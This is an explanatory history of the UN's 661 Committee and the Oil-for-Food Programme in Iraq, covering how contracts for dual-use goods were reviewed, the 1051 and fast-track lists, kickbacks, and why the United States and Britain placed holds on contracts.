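# Iraq's 661 Committee, the Review of Dual-Use Contracts and the Oil-for-Food Scandal

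## What were the Iraq sanctions, the 661 Committee and the Oil-for-Food Programme?

The Iraq sanctions were a United Nations embargo on most trade and financial dealings with Iraq. The Security Council imposed them in August 1990 in response to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, and they lasted until May 2003. The 661 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, supervised the sanctions and was made up of diplomats from the Council's fifteen member states. From 1996, the Oil-for-Food Programme (the Programme) let Iraq sell oil under UN supervision and use part of the proceeds to buy approved civilian goods. The money went into a UN-controlled escrow account, never directly to the Iraqi government.

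The fullest account of how this system worked is the Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005). Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, set up the inquiry in 2004 after allegations of corruption. It is usually called the Volcker inquiry after its chairman, the former US central banker Paul Volcker. Its staff held more than 1,100 interviews and collected over twelve million pages of documents. The account still has gaps because Russia and China withheld important information and some branches of the US government refused to cooperate.

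### From the embargo to the Programme

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and four days later the Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq through Resolution 661. A military coalition drove the Iraqis out in February 1991. In April the Council adopted Resolution 687, which kept the embargo in place and tied its end to disarmament. Iraq had to accept the inspection and destruction of its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, certain ballistic missiles, and the plants that made them. Food, medicine and health supplies were exempt. Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had met its weapons obligations.

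Iraq's hope that the Council would lift the sanctions under paragraph 22 explains most of what it did over the next four years. In August and September 1991, amid reports of hardship in Iraq, the Council offered a first version of oil-for-food in Resolutions 706 and 712. Iraq could sell up to $1.6 billion of oil in six months, the UN would hold the money and monitor the distribution of goods, and thirty percent of the money would compensate victims of the invasion. Iraq did not accept, and its ministers called the terms an assault on Iraqi sovereignty. The Independent Inquiry Committee considered this the ostensible reason and held that the leadership really feared a relief scheme would reduce the pressure on the Council to lift the sanctions altogether.

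The timing supports that reading. In July 1993 the two sides had a draft agreement in New York when the Iraqi delegation abruptly went home. Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN weapons inspectors, was in Baghdad that month, and his visit had given Iraq's leaders the impression that paragraph 22 might soon apply.

By early 1995 France, Russia and China were leaning towards easing the sanctions somewhat. The United States wanted to keep them but saw its support on the Council shrinking, so it led the drafting of an offer that Iraq would find harder to refuse. Civilian relief was thus also a way to preserve the embargo from the start. Resolution 986, adopted in April 1995, let Iraq sell more oil and ship it through two outlets, affirmed Iraq's sovereignty, and moved approval of Iraq's purchasing plans from the Council to the Secretary-General.

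Iraq refused again, and for a few months this looked like a shrewd decision. In June the inspectors reported that they had accounted for most of the banned weapons. On 5 August Iraq threatened to stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting the sanctions by the end of the month. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former overseer of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials quickly disclosed what they now said he had hidden, and admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents before the war. The Council then put off any easing of the sanctions indefinitely.

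Iraq had no prospect of relief under paragraph 22, and in January 1996 it agreed to negotiate. After some fifty meetings, Iraq and the UN signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 May 1996. The first oil left in December 1996 and the first goods arrived in March 1997. Resolution 986 had described the scheme as "a temporary measure", and the Council renewed it in phases of about 180 days, thirteen in all. The Council ended the sanctions on 22 May 2003, after the US-led invasion. The Programme closed on 21 November, when the occupation government took over its remaining business. ReliefWeb's *UN Office of the Iraq Programme* dates the closure of the UN office that ran it to 31 May 2004.

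### How the Programme grew

By 2002, the Programme was different from the one Iraq had agreed to. The Council had raised and then removed the ceiling on oil sales, and the list of things Iraq could buy had grown as more money became available.

| Date | Oil Iraq could sell per phase | Goods Iraq could buy |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | $2 billion | Food, medicine, health supplies and other essential civilian needs |
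| February 1998 | $5.256 billion | As before |
| May and June 1998 | $5.256 billion | Civilian infrastructure added, and up to $300 million of parts for the oil industry |
| December 1999 | No limit | As before |
| March 2000 | No limit | Allowance for oil-industry parts doubled to $600 million |
| 2002 | No limit | Ten more sectors, among them construction, culture and justice |

The Programme was expanded in 1998, mainly because the Secretary-General had found that Iraq's decaying infrastructure was undermining the value of the food and medicine. By 2003 it covered twenty-four sectors. The inclusion of infrastructure brought in far more dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods, such as trucks, that could also serve a military or weapons purpose. Iraqi officials later told the Independent Inquiry Committee that civilian ministries had often bought goods for the defence ministry, the military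 industries and the intelligence service, and that vehicles, especially trucks, were the most common item.

Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies under the programme. The Independent Inquiry Committee's volumes give different figures for the goods Iraq received. One lists about 5,704 suppliers, with $34.5 billion of goods for central and southern Iraq and $2.2 billion for the north. The summary volume lists 4,510 suppliers, with $32 billion of goods for central and southern Iraq and nearly $5 billion for the north. Both totals are roughly $37 billion.

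### Who did what

The Security Council set the Programme's terms and renewed them. In its early years, the Council's 661 Committee had dealt with small matters such as notices from people who wanted to donate food, requests for other exemptions, and flights to Baghdad. The Programme turned it into an operating body that approved the pricing formula for Iraqi oil and, until the Council narrowed its task in later years, decided on every contract for goods. The Independent Inquiry Committee called this role unprecedented and thought the 661 Committee's diplomats, most of whom had little experience of running complex projects, were poorly suited to it.

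The UN Secretariat, the permanent staff under the Secretary-General, ran the Oil-for-Food Programme. Boutros Boutros-Ghali was Secretary-General until the end of 1996, and Annan took over in January 1997. Two departments shared the work until October 1997, when Annan merged their tasks into a new Office of the Iraq Programme under Benon Sevan, a long-serving UN official. Its staff in New York checked the paperwork for goods contracts before the committee saw them, and its staff in Iraq observed how the goods were distributed. The Secretariat also hired the bank that held the escrow account and the private firms that inspected oil leaving Iraq and goods entering it.

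The people who administered the trade worked in different organisations from the weapons experts. UNSCOM, the weapons inspectorate that Ekeus led, dated from 1991, and UNMOVIC replaced it in December 1999. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, covered nuclear matters. The UN Office of the Iraq Programme described its own operation as "separate and distinct" from theirs. The inspectors were, however, notified of certain dual-use exports.

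Iraq's State Oil Marketing Organization sold the oil, and the country's civilian ministries bought the goods. But because of Saddam Hussein's treatment of the Kurds, the Council did not let his government run relief in the three northern Kurdish governorates of Dohuk, Erbil and Suleimaniyah. Nine UN agencies, including the World Food Programme and the World Health Organization, ran the relief there and bought most of the supplies.

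### How the committee decided

At its second meeting, in August 1990, the committee agreed to take all decisions by consensus. This gave each of its fifteen members a veto, including the ten that sat on the Council for only two years. The Council itself can act on nine votes, provided that none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against. The Independent Inquiry Committee searched the minutes but found no reason for the decision to require consensus.

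A contract was approved if no committee member objected within a set period. One kind of objection, called a hold, suspended the contract until the member that had placed it lifted it. The supplier and the Iraqi buyer could amend their contract to get a hold lifted, which the UN Office of the Iraq Programme listed in its glossary as the former purpose of an amendment.

Any one government on the 661 Committee could stop a shipment, but all fifteen had to agree to change a procedure or act against a company that broke the rules. The permanent members were divided even on whether the sanctions should continue, with the United States and Britain on one side and France, Russia and China on the other. As a result, the committee could be very strict about individual contracts while doing nothing about a pattern of abuse.

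The chair could not break a deadlock either. Chairs were ambassadors, usually from a Western European country without a permanent seat, while most other members sent junior diplomats. When members disagreed, the rules let the chair "undertake consultations" but do little else. One former chair described the role as "most miserable". Another recalled being free to say yes to whatever the permanent five had agreed, and a third was once shut out of a discussion between those five and the Secretariat on a significant sanctions question. The written rules support these accounts, though former chairs have an interest in portraying themselves as powerless and the inquiry quoted them anonymously. The permanent members also had the advantage of staying on the committee while elected members came and went, so they kept the files and remembered the precedents.

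The committee's rules were weakest on violations. The Council had set the committee up to monitor the sanctions, but the rules required it to act on a reported breach only if the report concerned illegal arms trafficking. It had no duty to investigate or even report other violations, including fraud within the Programme. In January 1999 Celso Amorim of Brazil, then president of the Council, tried to change this by issuing a note with the stated agreement of all Council members. The note proposed that sanctions committees seek to clarify every alleged violation, ask the Secretariat for relevant press reports, and write "clear provisions for strict action" into their guidelines. The Independent Inquiry Committee found no sign in the meeting notes that the 661 Committee ever discussed the note.

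The 661 Committee held 247 formal meetings between 1990 and 2003. Its rules allowed public meetings, but it opened none of them to the public, so outsiders had little chance to see how it worked. Members spoke more frankly in informal meetings, for which nobody kept regular minutes.

### Iraq's choice of trading partners

The Council let Iraq choose who bought its oil and, outside the Kurdish north, who supplied its goods. The UN's reasoning dated from the first offer. In September 1991 Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar reported that it would be most efficient for Iraq to market its oil in line with its normal trading practices, and that it "would be highly unusual" for the UN to trade Iraqi oil itself. He added that it would not be practical for the UN to buy the goods.

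In April 1996, Boutros-Ghali showed the draft memorandum to American and British diplomats, who tightened it in several places. For instance, Iraq's distribution plan now needed the Secretary-General's "approval", where the draft had said "review". Nobody reopened the choice of trading partners, because everyone assumed that oil and goods would be sold at fair market value and that the trader's identity would therefore hardly matter.

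According to its own officials, Iraq decided early on to reward companies from countries that favoured an end to the sanctions. Russian companies bought $19.3 billion of oil, nearly a third of the total and four times as much as those of any other country. Chinese companies bought $4.9 billion, including purchases by a London subsidiary of a Chinese state firm, and French companies $4.4 billion. The United States ranked twenty-sixth by its companies' purchases, although thirty-six percent of the oil ended up there. Among suppliers of goods, Russian firms sold $3.8 billion and French firms $3.0 billion, against $406.5 million for American and British firms together. These figures probably overstate the favouritism somewhat, since companies from disfavoured countries applied through subsidiaries in favoured ones. From 1998 Iraq also granted rights to buy oil to individuals it thought useful,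 including politicians, diplomats and journalists, who could pass them to a trading company for a commission. From 2000 it required those doing business with it to make secret payments outside the escrow account.

The Independent Inquiry Committee called Iraq's freedom to choose a "basic but flawed assumption" of the Programme, but conceded that the UN may have been right about efficiency. The Council probably could not have had a Programme on other terms. Iraq had turned down the 1991 offers even though Pérez de Cuéllar's plan for them let it do both the selling and the buying, and it was unlikely to have welcomed the UN trading on its behalf. The claim that UN purchasing was impractical looks weaker in hindsight, since UN agencies did buy goods for the north. But by the inquiry's more detailed count, purchases for the rest of the country were more than fifteen times as large.

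## How was a contract to supply goods reviewed before May 2002?

A contract to sell water pumps to Iraq went from an Iraqi state buyer to the supplier's own government, then to the Office of the Iraq Programme in New York, and finally to the fifteen governments on the 661 Committee. The committee agreed on these procedures in August 1996, before any oil had been sold, and its chairman, Tono Eitel, sent them to the Security Council in *Letter dated 8 August 1996* (Eitel, 1996). They changed little until the end of 1999, when the Council began to let the Secretariat approve some goods without the committee.

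### From the purchasing plan to the approval letter

The pumps first had to appear on Iraq's distribution plan. At the start of each phase, Iraq listed the goods it meant to buy and how much it would spend in each sector. UN staff and agencies commented on the draft, the Secretary-General approved it, and the list then went to the committee and to all states. This approval did not bind the committee. Annan approved a later plan "without prejudice" to the committee's own procedures, in a letter published by the United Nations (2002).

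The plan was also easy to revise. If Iraq had left a pump off the plan, it could ask to add it. The United Nations index to the plan for Phase IX, which began in December 2000, records six amendments to the list for Iraq's General Establishment for Water and Sewerage. The last dates from January 2002, months after the phase had ended.

The Iraqi buyer negotiated directly with the supplier. The supplier could not submit its own application to the UN, so it gave the contract to its country's permanent mission, the equivalent of an embassy to the UN, which filed the application. Governments differed in how much they checked contracts at this stage. Swedish officials told the Independent Inquiry Committee that an application went through their National Board of Trade, which issued export licences, then through European Union lawyers and the mission. Russia's Ministry of Agriculture looked at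 a contract's financial terms only if one of the parties raised a concern. A French official said that France chose its companies carefully and regarded the UN Secretariat as a second "filter" against inflated prices.

A processing unit at the Office of the Iraq Programme checked that the paperwork was complete and gave the application a reference number. Customs experts then compared the items and quantities with the plan and read the price and other terms. If they found a problem, the office marked the application "non-compliant" and asked the mission for a correction or more information. In February 1998 Annan gave the office two business days to process each application that met the requirements.

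The office then circulated the application to the committee with a short customs report. The committee's deadline and powers depended on the goods.

| Goods | Time to object | What the committee could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and health supplies | Two business days | Payment from the escrow account, but not the shipment |
| Food | Two business days | Payment from the escrow account, but not the shipment |
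| Other civilian goods, such as water pumps | Seven days | Payment and the shipment itself |

Under this "no objection" rule, a member could place a hold on the pumps, or could end consideration of the contract by blocking it. UN News' *Iraq* listed water pumps among the goods that members had put on hold in one week. Members often cited missing technical specifications and possible dual use as reasons for holds.

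If nobody objected, the committee issued an approval letter, which allowed the supplier to ship the pumps and made it eligible for payment. Iraq's central bank could then ask the escrow bank to open a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller presents specified documents. The documents included the approval letter and confirmation that the goods had reached Iraq.

The committee's procedures told the Secretariat's experts to check the details of price and value, whether the goods were on the plan, and whether the escrow account held enough money. The procedures did not ask the experts to judge whether goods could have a military use. That task fell mainly to the committee's members, few of whom had the staff to do it. The American mission sent every application to Washington, where the State, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence agencies examined it. In London,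 the customs service, the export control department and the defence ministry took part in the review. Germany and Japan also read applications closely while they sat on the Security Council. Most other members relied on the Americans and the British to spot dual-use goods.

Fifteen governments formally reviewed each contract, but Darko Mocibob, a programme officer in the Office of the Iraq Programme, told the inquiry that after the reforms of December 1999 only the United States and Britain received the full documents for each application. When other members let a contract pass, they usually had not studied it.

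### What the customs experts could judge

National governments lent the customs experts to the UN, which paid them as consultants. The office tried to prevent conflicts of interest. The experts were meant to serve no more than two years, could not review contracts submitted by their home country's mission, and dealt with suppliers only through the missions. They also had to review contracts in the order they arrived, except in cases of approved humanitarian need.

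These rules did not reduce the workload. The Independent Inquiry Committee found that the number of contracts rose from several hundred in the early phases to nearly 4,000 in Phase VII, which ended in mid-2000. The number of line items, the separate goods listed in a contract, rose more than twentyfold, from 8,571 in Phase I to 184,647 in Phase VIII. The staff who processed contracts grew sevenfold, from seven in December 1997 to forty-nine at the end of 2002. The office had fifteen customs experts by 2003. If it had had that many in Phase VIII, each would have had to review more than ninety line items every working day.

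The contracts also became harder to judge. After the Programme expanded in 1998, the experts had to price specialised equipment for power stations, waterworks and oilfields. By 2001 they were also reading clauses on training, performance bonds and goods supplied "free of charge". Service contracts had become common, and the experts found them "nearly impossible" to price.

The customs experts had few tools for checking prices. In 1997 a UN auditor noted that, unlike the oil overseers, they had no access to the commodity bulletins that reported world prices. By 2000 they were judging prices from internet searches and previously processed contracts. Comparison with earlier contracts would miss overcharging if many suppliers raised their prices together, because the earlier prices would be inflated too.

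Felicity Johnston, who headed the customs experts from 1999 to 2003, told the inquiry that pricing was "an area of weakness". When a price looked high, her staff asked the supplier to explain it. They accepted any explanation that sounded credible, such as a rise in the price of steel, without checking it. In their reports to the committee, they rarely said more than that a price seemed high or was higher than before. Johnston attributed this to limited resources and a "culture of caution" about suggesting wrongdoing without specific evidence. The experts were also under pressure to keep relief goods moving.

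In March 2001, after press reports that Iraq was taking kickbacks from suppliers, Benon Sevan ordered a review of how the office checked prices. Farid Zarif, who ran the contracts division, replied that the customs experts were "not actually experts in international commodities markets" and would need a price specialist for each sector. Sevan proposed hiring one or two commodity experts, but Johnston doubted that this would solve the problem. The office instead asked Palani Raj, whom it already employed as an expert on dual-use goods, to build a database of prices for commonly ordered items. The inquiry found no sign that the database helped detect the price increases that paid for the kickbacks.

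Sevan still did not hire the specialists, although the account that paid for the Programme's administration had a surplus of $229 million at the end of 1999. Annan later told the inquiry that the UN should probably have had "many more customs people". Extra staff would have helped more with ordinary goods such as trucks or wheat, which have a market price, than with equipment made specially for Iraq. Mocibob pointed out that there was often nothing comparable to such equipment on the market.

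It was also unclear what the experts could do about a price they thought too high. In June 1996 the United States had proposed "humanitarian contract examiners", who would compare prices with world markets and look for signs of fraud. The Americans feared that Iraq would use the contracts to collect illicit payments. UN officials noted practical and legal objections, and worried that Iraq might use the proposal as a pretext to reopen negotiations. But other committee members put up little opposition, and the inquiry could not establish why the committee did not adopt the idea.

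The committee's procedures treated oil and goods differently. According to Eitel's text, the oil overseers had to check that each contract had a fair price and no attempt at fraud, and they could approve or reject it on the committee's behalf. The experts who reviewed goods only had to examine the price and "inform the Committee of their findings".

Johnston read this as a duty to report and did not think her staff could reject a contract outright. They could question a supplier and request an amendment, and an application became inactive if the supplier did not answer. She was irritated when a British letter in April 2001 suggested that the office could have declined to circulate certain contracts that gave Iraq a chance to obtain uncontrolled revenue. Mocibob agreed that overpricing was not a ground for rejection, although the office had turned away thousands of contracts on technicalities.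 When investigators asked him about a contract for 100 pencils at $10,000, he conceded that an expert could have rejected it.

The wording of the procedures supports Johnston, but in practice the office had more leverage than she and Mocibob described. Zarif wrote in 2001 that the office moved applications with excessively high or low prices to non-compliant status until the supplier explained the prices in writing. It could therefore delay a suspicious contract for as long as it found the explanation unconvincing, but its staff rarely did so.

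### The 1051 list

A separate system covered goods that could help Iraq rebuild its banned weapons. The committee designed it with UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Eitel (1995) sent the design to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 7 December 1995*. The Council approved it in March 1996 in Resolution 1051 (UN Security Council, 1996), and the goods it covered became known as the 1051 list.

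The system was meant to supply information and was "not a regime for international licensing". Its designers intended it for the period after the embargo, when Iraq would be free to buy most of these goods. Both Iraq and the supplier's government had to report a sale before shipment, naming the supplier, the item, the end user and the expected shipping date. The reports went to a joint unit of the two inspectorates in New York. The inspectors could then compare the two accounts of a sale with each other and with what they found in Iraq. If they found a listed item that should have been reported but had not been, there was a strong presumption that Iraq had bought it for a prohibited purpose, and they could have it destroyed or removed.

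While the embargo lasted, the 661 Committee still had to approve each sale of a listed item, with advice from UNSCOM or the agency. If it approved a sale, it told the inspectors so that they could monitor the item in Iraq. For contracts under the Programme, the 1051 list therefore identified goods that the committee should treat with caution and that inspectors should check later.

Much of this depended on inspectors being in Iraq. They were to tag equipment as it arrived, verify where it was, and look for new sites that needed monitoring. They could also inspect any border crossing without notice and have Iraq impound a consignment until they had opened it. The designers thought the system could work without checking every import, but only if inspectors could make "unrestricted inspections throughout Iraq".

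These tasks stopped when the inspectors left in December 1998. Experts in New York could still do work such as receiving the reports, advising the committee and checking whether Iraq was ordering more of an item than its civilian industry needed. The list also stayed in use. In January 2000 the United Nations reported that the Office of the Iraq Programme would notify the committee of listed items in its weekly reports. But when committee members considered a dual-use item such as a pump, they could no longer count on a weapons inspector to find out where it went. This gave the United States and Britain a stronger reason to stop such goods before they were shipped.

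UN relief staff remained in Iraq, and the office began having them gather information on how goods were used. In August 2001 Sevan added "Monitoring" to the name of the contracts section, partly to reflect this work. The staff were a limited substitute, since their main job was to observe the distribution of relief.

### The fast-track lists

By 1999 the Council was under pressure to speed up approvals and reduce holds. Resolution 1284, adopted that December, allowed the committee to approve whole categories of goods in advance. The Secretariat proposed lists of items with no foreseeable military use, and the committee approved them. If a contract contained only listed items, the Office of the Iraq Programme could then approve it alone and notify the committee. The lists were called the "green lists" or the "fast track".

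The first categories on the fast track were food, medicines and medical supplies, basic educational items, and standard medical and agricultural equipment. Water and sanitation followed in 2000 under Resolution 1302. In May 2001 the committee approved a list of 100 electrical items, as UN News' *Iraq sanctions committee designates electricity-related items for quick approval* (2001) reported. The fast track then covered eight sectors: food, health, education, agriculture, water and sanitation, housing, electricity, and parts for the oil industry. Resolution 1284 provided for a group of experts to approve contracts for oil parts from lists the committee had agreed for each project.

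The fast-track procedure started slowly. In a September 2000 briefing published by the United Nations, Sevan told the Council that his office had processed 762 fast-track applications worth $1.792 billion. They made up 13.6 percent of the humanitarian applications approved or notified since the procedure began early that year. By May 2001 the number had tripled to 2,314 contracts, worth more than $4.76 billion.

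Most contracts still went to the committee, which reviewed any contract that included an item on the 1051 list or an item missing from the fast-track lists. A contract for standard water pumps could take the fast track only if every part was listed. Goods such as complex equipment for power and water systems were the most likely to be delayed and also the hardest to put on a list of harmless items.

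The fast track was designed around the risk of military use, and it weakened the check on prices. Harmless goods could be just as overpriced as dangerous ones, but their contracts no longer needed the committee's approval to go ahead. The office sometimes sent a fast-track contract to the committee because of concerns about the price. Otherwise, the customs experts were the last to look at the price before approval, and they believed they had no authority to reject it.

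## Why did the United States and Britain block so many contracts, and with what effect on civilians?

The United States and Britain blocked contracts mainly because they feared that Iraq would use civilian goods for weapons, and because nobody could reliably check whether it did after the inspectors left in December 1998. American officials also blocked goods that UN weapons experts did not object to, left contracts waiting because they were short of staff, and released some contracts while they were seeking other governments' votes. The holds slowed the repair of Iraq's water and power systems, but nobody has produced a reliable estimate of the illness or deaths they caused.

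### How the holds grew

In November 1999, 389 contracts worth $1.04 billion were on hold. Reuters (1999) reported from UN lists that the United States alone had placed 337 of these holds, Britain alone 29, and the two together 23. The United States had therefore objected to 93 percent of the blocked contracts and Britain to 13 percent.

The total grew about fivefold in little more than two years. Katzman's report for the US Congress, *Iraq: Oil-For-Food Program* (2000), gave a figure for November 2000. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), by Congress's investigative arm, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gave one for April 2002. The Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq, a British group, circulated a UN total from around the end of 2001.

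| Date | Value on hold | Contracts on hold | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | $1.04 billion | 389 | Reuters |
| November 2000 | $2.3 billion | Not given | Katzman |
| 11 May 2001 | $3.7 billion | Not given | UN News |
| Around the end of 2001 | Nearly $5 billion | At least 1,265 | Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq |
| Early 2002 | $5.32 billion | Not given | UN News |
| April 2002 | $5.1 billion | More than 2,100 | GAO |

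The value of contracts on hold appears to have peaked in early 2002. In February, Reuters' *Washington Blocks* (2002) reported a record $5.3 billion, made up of $4.6 billion of humanitarian supplies and $703 million of oil equipment. The United States had placed nearly all of these holds, and GAO put the US share at about 90 percent in April. Iraq's government claimed that $8 billion was blocked and blamed the United States and Britain equally. UN officials told Reuters that Iraq was counting every unapproved contract, including those the UN had not yet processed and those suppliers had drawn up badly.

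A single electricity contract could make up more than half the value of the contracts released or put on hold in a week. The United Nations reported that the 661 Committee released contracts worth $201.4 million in the week to 4 May 2001, including one electricity contract worth $110 million. In the following week, the committee released 24 contracts worth $42 million, and its members placed holds on another 24 worth $238.4 million, including one electricity contract worth $147 million.

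The United States maintained in 2000 that the committee approved 90 percent of contracts and that holds had little effect. The approval figure was roughly right. In June 2001, holds affected 14 percent of all contracts circulated to the committee. But the holds fell heavily on equipment that other goods depended on. Electricity accounted for $765 million of the $2.3 billion on hold in November 2000, or a third. *Cool War* (2002), by Joy Gordon, an academic who studies the ethics of international relations, reported that nearly a third of water and sanitation contracts and a quarter of electricity contracts were on hold in September 2001. Gordon had obtained confidential UN documents from anonymous sources, so her figures are hard for outsiders to check, but those for the total on hold agree with the published ones.

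### Missing specifications and suspected dual use

Almost no holds concerned suspicious prices. If a contract was on hold for missing specifications, the supplier could get the hold lifted by sending them. But when a committee member suspected that the goods could also have a military use, more documents might not help, because the dispute was about how much risk to accept.

GAO found that some contracts on hold in April 2002 lacked technical details, while others included items with possible military uses. Water supply trucks worth $34 million were on hold pending details of their composition and load capacity. A $9.2 million contract for oil-well equipment included detonators and explosive charges, and a $1.5 million contract for tyre-making equipment and insecticides included proscribed dual-use chemicals.

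In practice the two reasons overlapped. A reviewer who worried that a truck might carry chemical agents would ask what its tank was made of, and the hold would then look like a request for information. Some requests were hard to take seriously. For example, the United States kept a hold on a contract for agricultural bagging equipment until the UN documented that the "manual" placing of bags on a spout meant that a person placed them there.

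Holds sometimes continued even after the information had been sent. A French delegate complained in April 2000 that a contract for intensive-care ventilators had been on hold for more than five months, although his government had answered the questions promptly and in detail. Gordon also described a half-million-dollar contract for medical equipment that the United States blocked in February 2000. The supplier spent two years answering questions, and the United States then gave a different reason and kept the hold. She wrote that by September 2001 nearly $1 billion of medical equipment was still on hold after suppliers had provided everything asked of them. That would have been a large part of all the goods then on hold, and her article does not give enough evidence for the figure.

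Some contracts were held up by slow reviews rather than by objections to particular items. In April 2000 the United States told the committee that it had just released $275 million of contracts, and that it had assigned more money and people to the reviews but had not changed its policy. It was in effect admitting that a shortage of reviewers had delayed goods. By 2002 GAO estimated that sixty American officials were examining proposed sales of sensitive goods, which was more than the Office of the Iraq Programme had processing contracts.

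The committee's practice also inflated the totals on hold. GAO reported that members had to hold an entire contract if one item in it was objectionable, so a suspect control unit could stop a whole power station. The $5.1 billion on hold in April 2002 was therefore the full value of the contracts containing suspect goods, not the value of those goods alone. The practice also gave Iraq and its suppliers a reason to split up large contracts, though that would have meant more applications to review.

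### Vaccines, water, electricity and telephones

The clearest case of an unjustified hold concerned vaccines. In early 2001 the United States was blocking $280 million of medical supplies, including incubators, heart equipment and vaccines against infant hepatitis, tetanus and diphtheria. According to Gordon, American officials argued that the vaccines contained weakened live cultures from which Iraq might grow a dangerous strain. European experts on biological weapons said this was impossible, and UNICEF and the UN's health agencies also objected. Standard tetanus and diphtheria vaccines contain inactivated toxin, not live bacteria, so either the American argument was wrong or Gordon's account of it is incomplete. The United States lifted the holds in March 2001, after the *Washington Post* and Reuters reported on them, which suggests that officials had not thought the danger serious.

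Water tankers were a harder case to judge. The United States blocked them in 2001 because they might carry chemical weapons. UN weapons experts at UNMOVIC had no objection to the tankers and replied that those with that type of lining were not on the 1051 list. A good's absence from the list did not prove it harmless, but the drought in Iraq strengthened the case for allowing the tankers. Gordon counted nearly 200 humanitarian contracts in September 2001 over which the United States and the UN experts disagreed in this way.

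Iraq's government made the same complaint in its *Letter dated 24 June 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (2001). Its ambassador cited a contract that the United States had held on the grounds that it contained listed items, although the committee's experts had said it contained none. He also cited insecticides for controlling disease-carrying insects, which the committee had approved in Phase VI and the United States held in Phase VIII. Iraq was not a neutral witness, and insecticides raise a concern because their chemistry is related to that of nerve agents. But Phase VI began in May 1999, five months after the inspectors left, so their absence cannot explain why the Americans changed their minds. The Americans may have been worried about the quantities Iraq was accumulating.

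The UN's handling of chlorine shows that it could control a dangerous good without blocking it. Waterworks need chlorine to disinfect water, but it can also be used as a chemical weapon. The committee regularly let it in, and UN staff tracked every canister from the contract to the disposal of the empty container. The United States nevertheless blocked safety equipment for handling chlorine, including equipment for the UN employees who monitored it. Tracking thousands of pumps and spare parts this closely would have been harder, but the example suggests that monitoring was sometimes an alternative to a hold.

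Electricity involved larger contracts. American officials wanted full specifications and assurance that equipment would not help to rebuild weapons programmes. UN officials answered that hospitals, water treatment and food storage all needed power. According to notes by the campaigner Rai, *UN Secretary-General's report on Oil-for-food Programme* (2001), the Secretary-General expected the electricity shortfall in central and southern Iraq that summer to be 183 percent of the previous summer's. Gordon wrote that the United States had blocked "most purchases" of materials for generating electricity since 1991. That is too strong for the Programme's years, because by the end of 2001, according to GAO, the Programme had allocated $2.6 billion to electricity, nearly all of it for goods that the committee had approved. Delay is a better description than prohibition, although delayed equipment could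 not supply power until it arrived.

In April 2000 the French delegate said that almost 90 percent of telecommunications contracts were on hold. The American and British delegates replied that the goods were dual-use, needed monitoring, and could not be approved without detailed technical information. The French delegate pointed out that a monitoring system existed and that the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for the field, had helped to assess the projects. The security concern was stronger here than for some other goods, because an army can use a modern telephone network much as civilians do, and a UN observer who finds the equipment installed in a telephone exchange still does not know who is using the lines. When the United States and Russia negotiated a list of controlled goods in 2002, they included telecommunications and fibre optics. Russia had no wish to prolong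 the sanctions, so its agreement suggests that the concern had some basis, although holding nearly every contract was still an extreme response.

### The case for the holds

After the inspectors left, the UN had 158 relief observers in Iraq, but GAO noted that they did not follow every item to its final use. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq: Oil-For-Food Program, Illicit Trade, and Investigations* (2007) said the United States and Britain scrutinized contracts closely because these observers were not trained as weapons inspectors.

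Iraq's conduct had also given grounds for this distrust. In January 1999 the departing inspectorate, UNSCOM, reported that Iraq had substantially misled the UN about its banned weapons and could not account for items such as mustard-filled artillery shells and bombs filled with biological agents. GAO also cited several cases of smuggling. In 1995, for example, Jordan intercepted 115 Russian-made gyroscopes designed for long-range missiles on their way to Iraq.

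These cases show what Iraq was trying to buy, but they do little to justify holds on Programme contracts. The smuggling that GAO described bypassed the UN, and much of it took place before the Programme started. Iraq had little reason to list missile gyroscopes in an application that sixty American officials would read. However, some of the suspicion of trucks was justified, because civilian ministries bought vehicles for the military.

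Iraq's record and the absence of inspectors do not by themselves account for the number of American holds. British officials also reviewed every contract, knew the same record and faced the same lack of inspectors, yet in November 1999 they had objected to 52 contracts and the Americans to 360. Britain may have left objections to its ally, since one hold was enough to stop a contract. The two governments may also have disagreed about how much risk to accept.

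### The case against them

A member faced no deadline for lifting a hold and did not have to produce evidence that satisfied the weapons inspectors. The Office of the Iraq Programme did not publish the names of the countries that placed holds, and the committee restricted access to its minutes. A government could therefore maintain a weak objection for years with few consequences for itself. The holds on vaccines ended quickly once the press had reported them, which suggests that secrecy had helped keep them in place.

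Some of the objections had no apparent connection with weapons. In 2000 a Syrian company asked the committee to approve a contract to mill flour for Iraq, which was growing wheat but lacked the capacity to grind it. Russia, China, France and Argentina supported the contract. The American delegate said that there "should be no hurry", that Iraq's flour requirement had been met, and that the committee should wait for a study by the World Food Programme. The British delegate asked how the request fitted into the food programme and raised questions about transport and insurance. The contract did not go ahead.

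The United States also used holds as bargaining chips. In June 2001, while seeking support for a reform of the sanctions, it announced that it would lift holds on $800 million of contracts, a quarter of them with important members of the Security Council. A few weeks later it released $80 million of Chinese contracts, some of which it had blocked as dual-use. China and France came to support the reform, but Russia did not. Gordon reported that the United States then placed holds on nearly every Russian contract, and that it lifted holds on $740 million of Russian contracts when Russia agreed to a revised proposal in 2002. *Willful Blindness* (2010), a review of Gordon's later book in the Middle Eastern affairs publication MERIP, also concluded that Washington had repeatedly traded holds for votes.

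The trades show that American officials were willing to give up many of their objections for a political gain, though not that all the original objections were insincere. The negotiations may simply have led officials to look again at old files, but goods do not become safer because the supplier's government changes its vote, and the amounts are too large to dismiss as a coincidence.

France, Russia and China had commercial reasons to complain about holds, because their companies did much of the business with Iraq. But MERIP pointed out that most complaints came from elected Council members such as Ecuador and Ukraine, which had nothing to gain from pleasing Baghdad. Sevan also wrote to the committee's chair expressing "grave concern" at the surge in holds.

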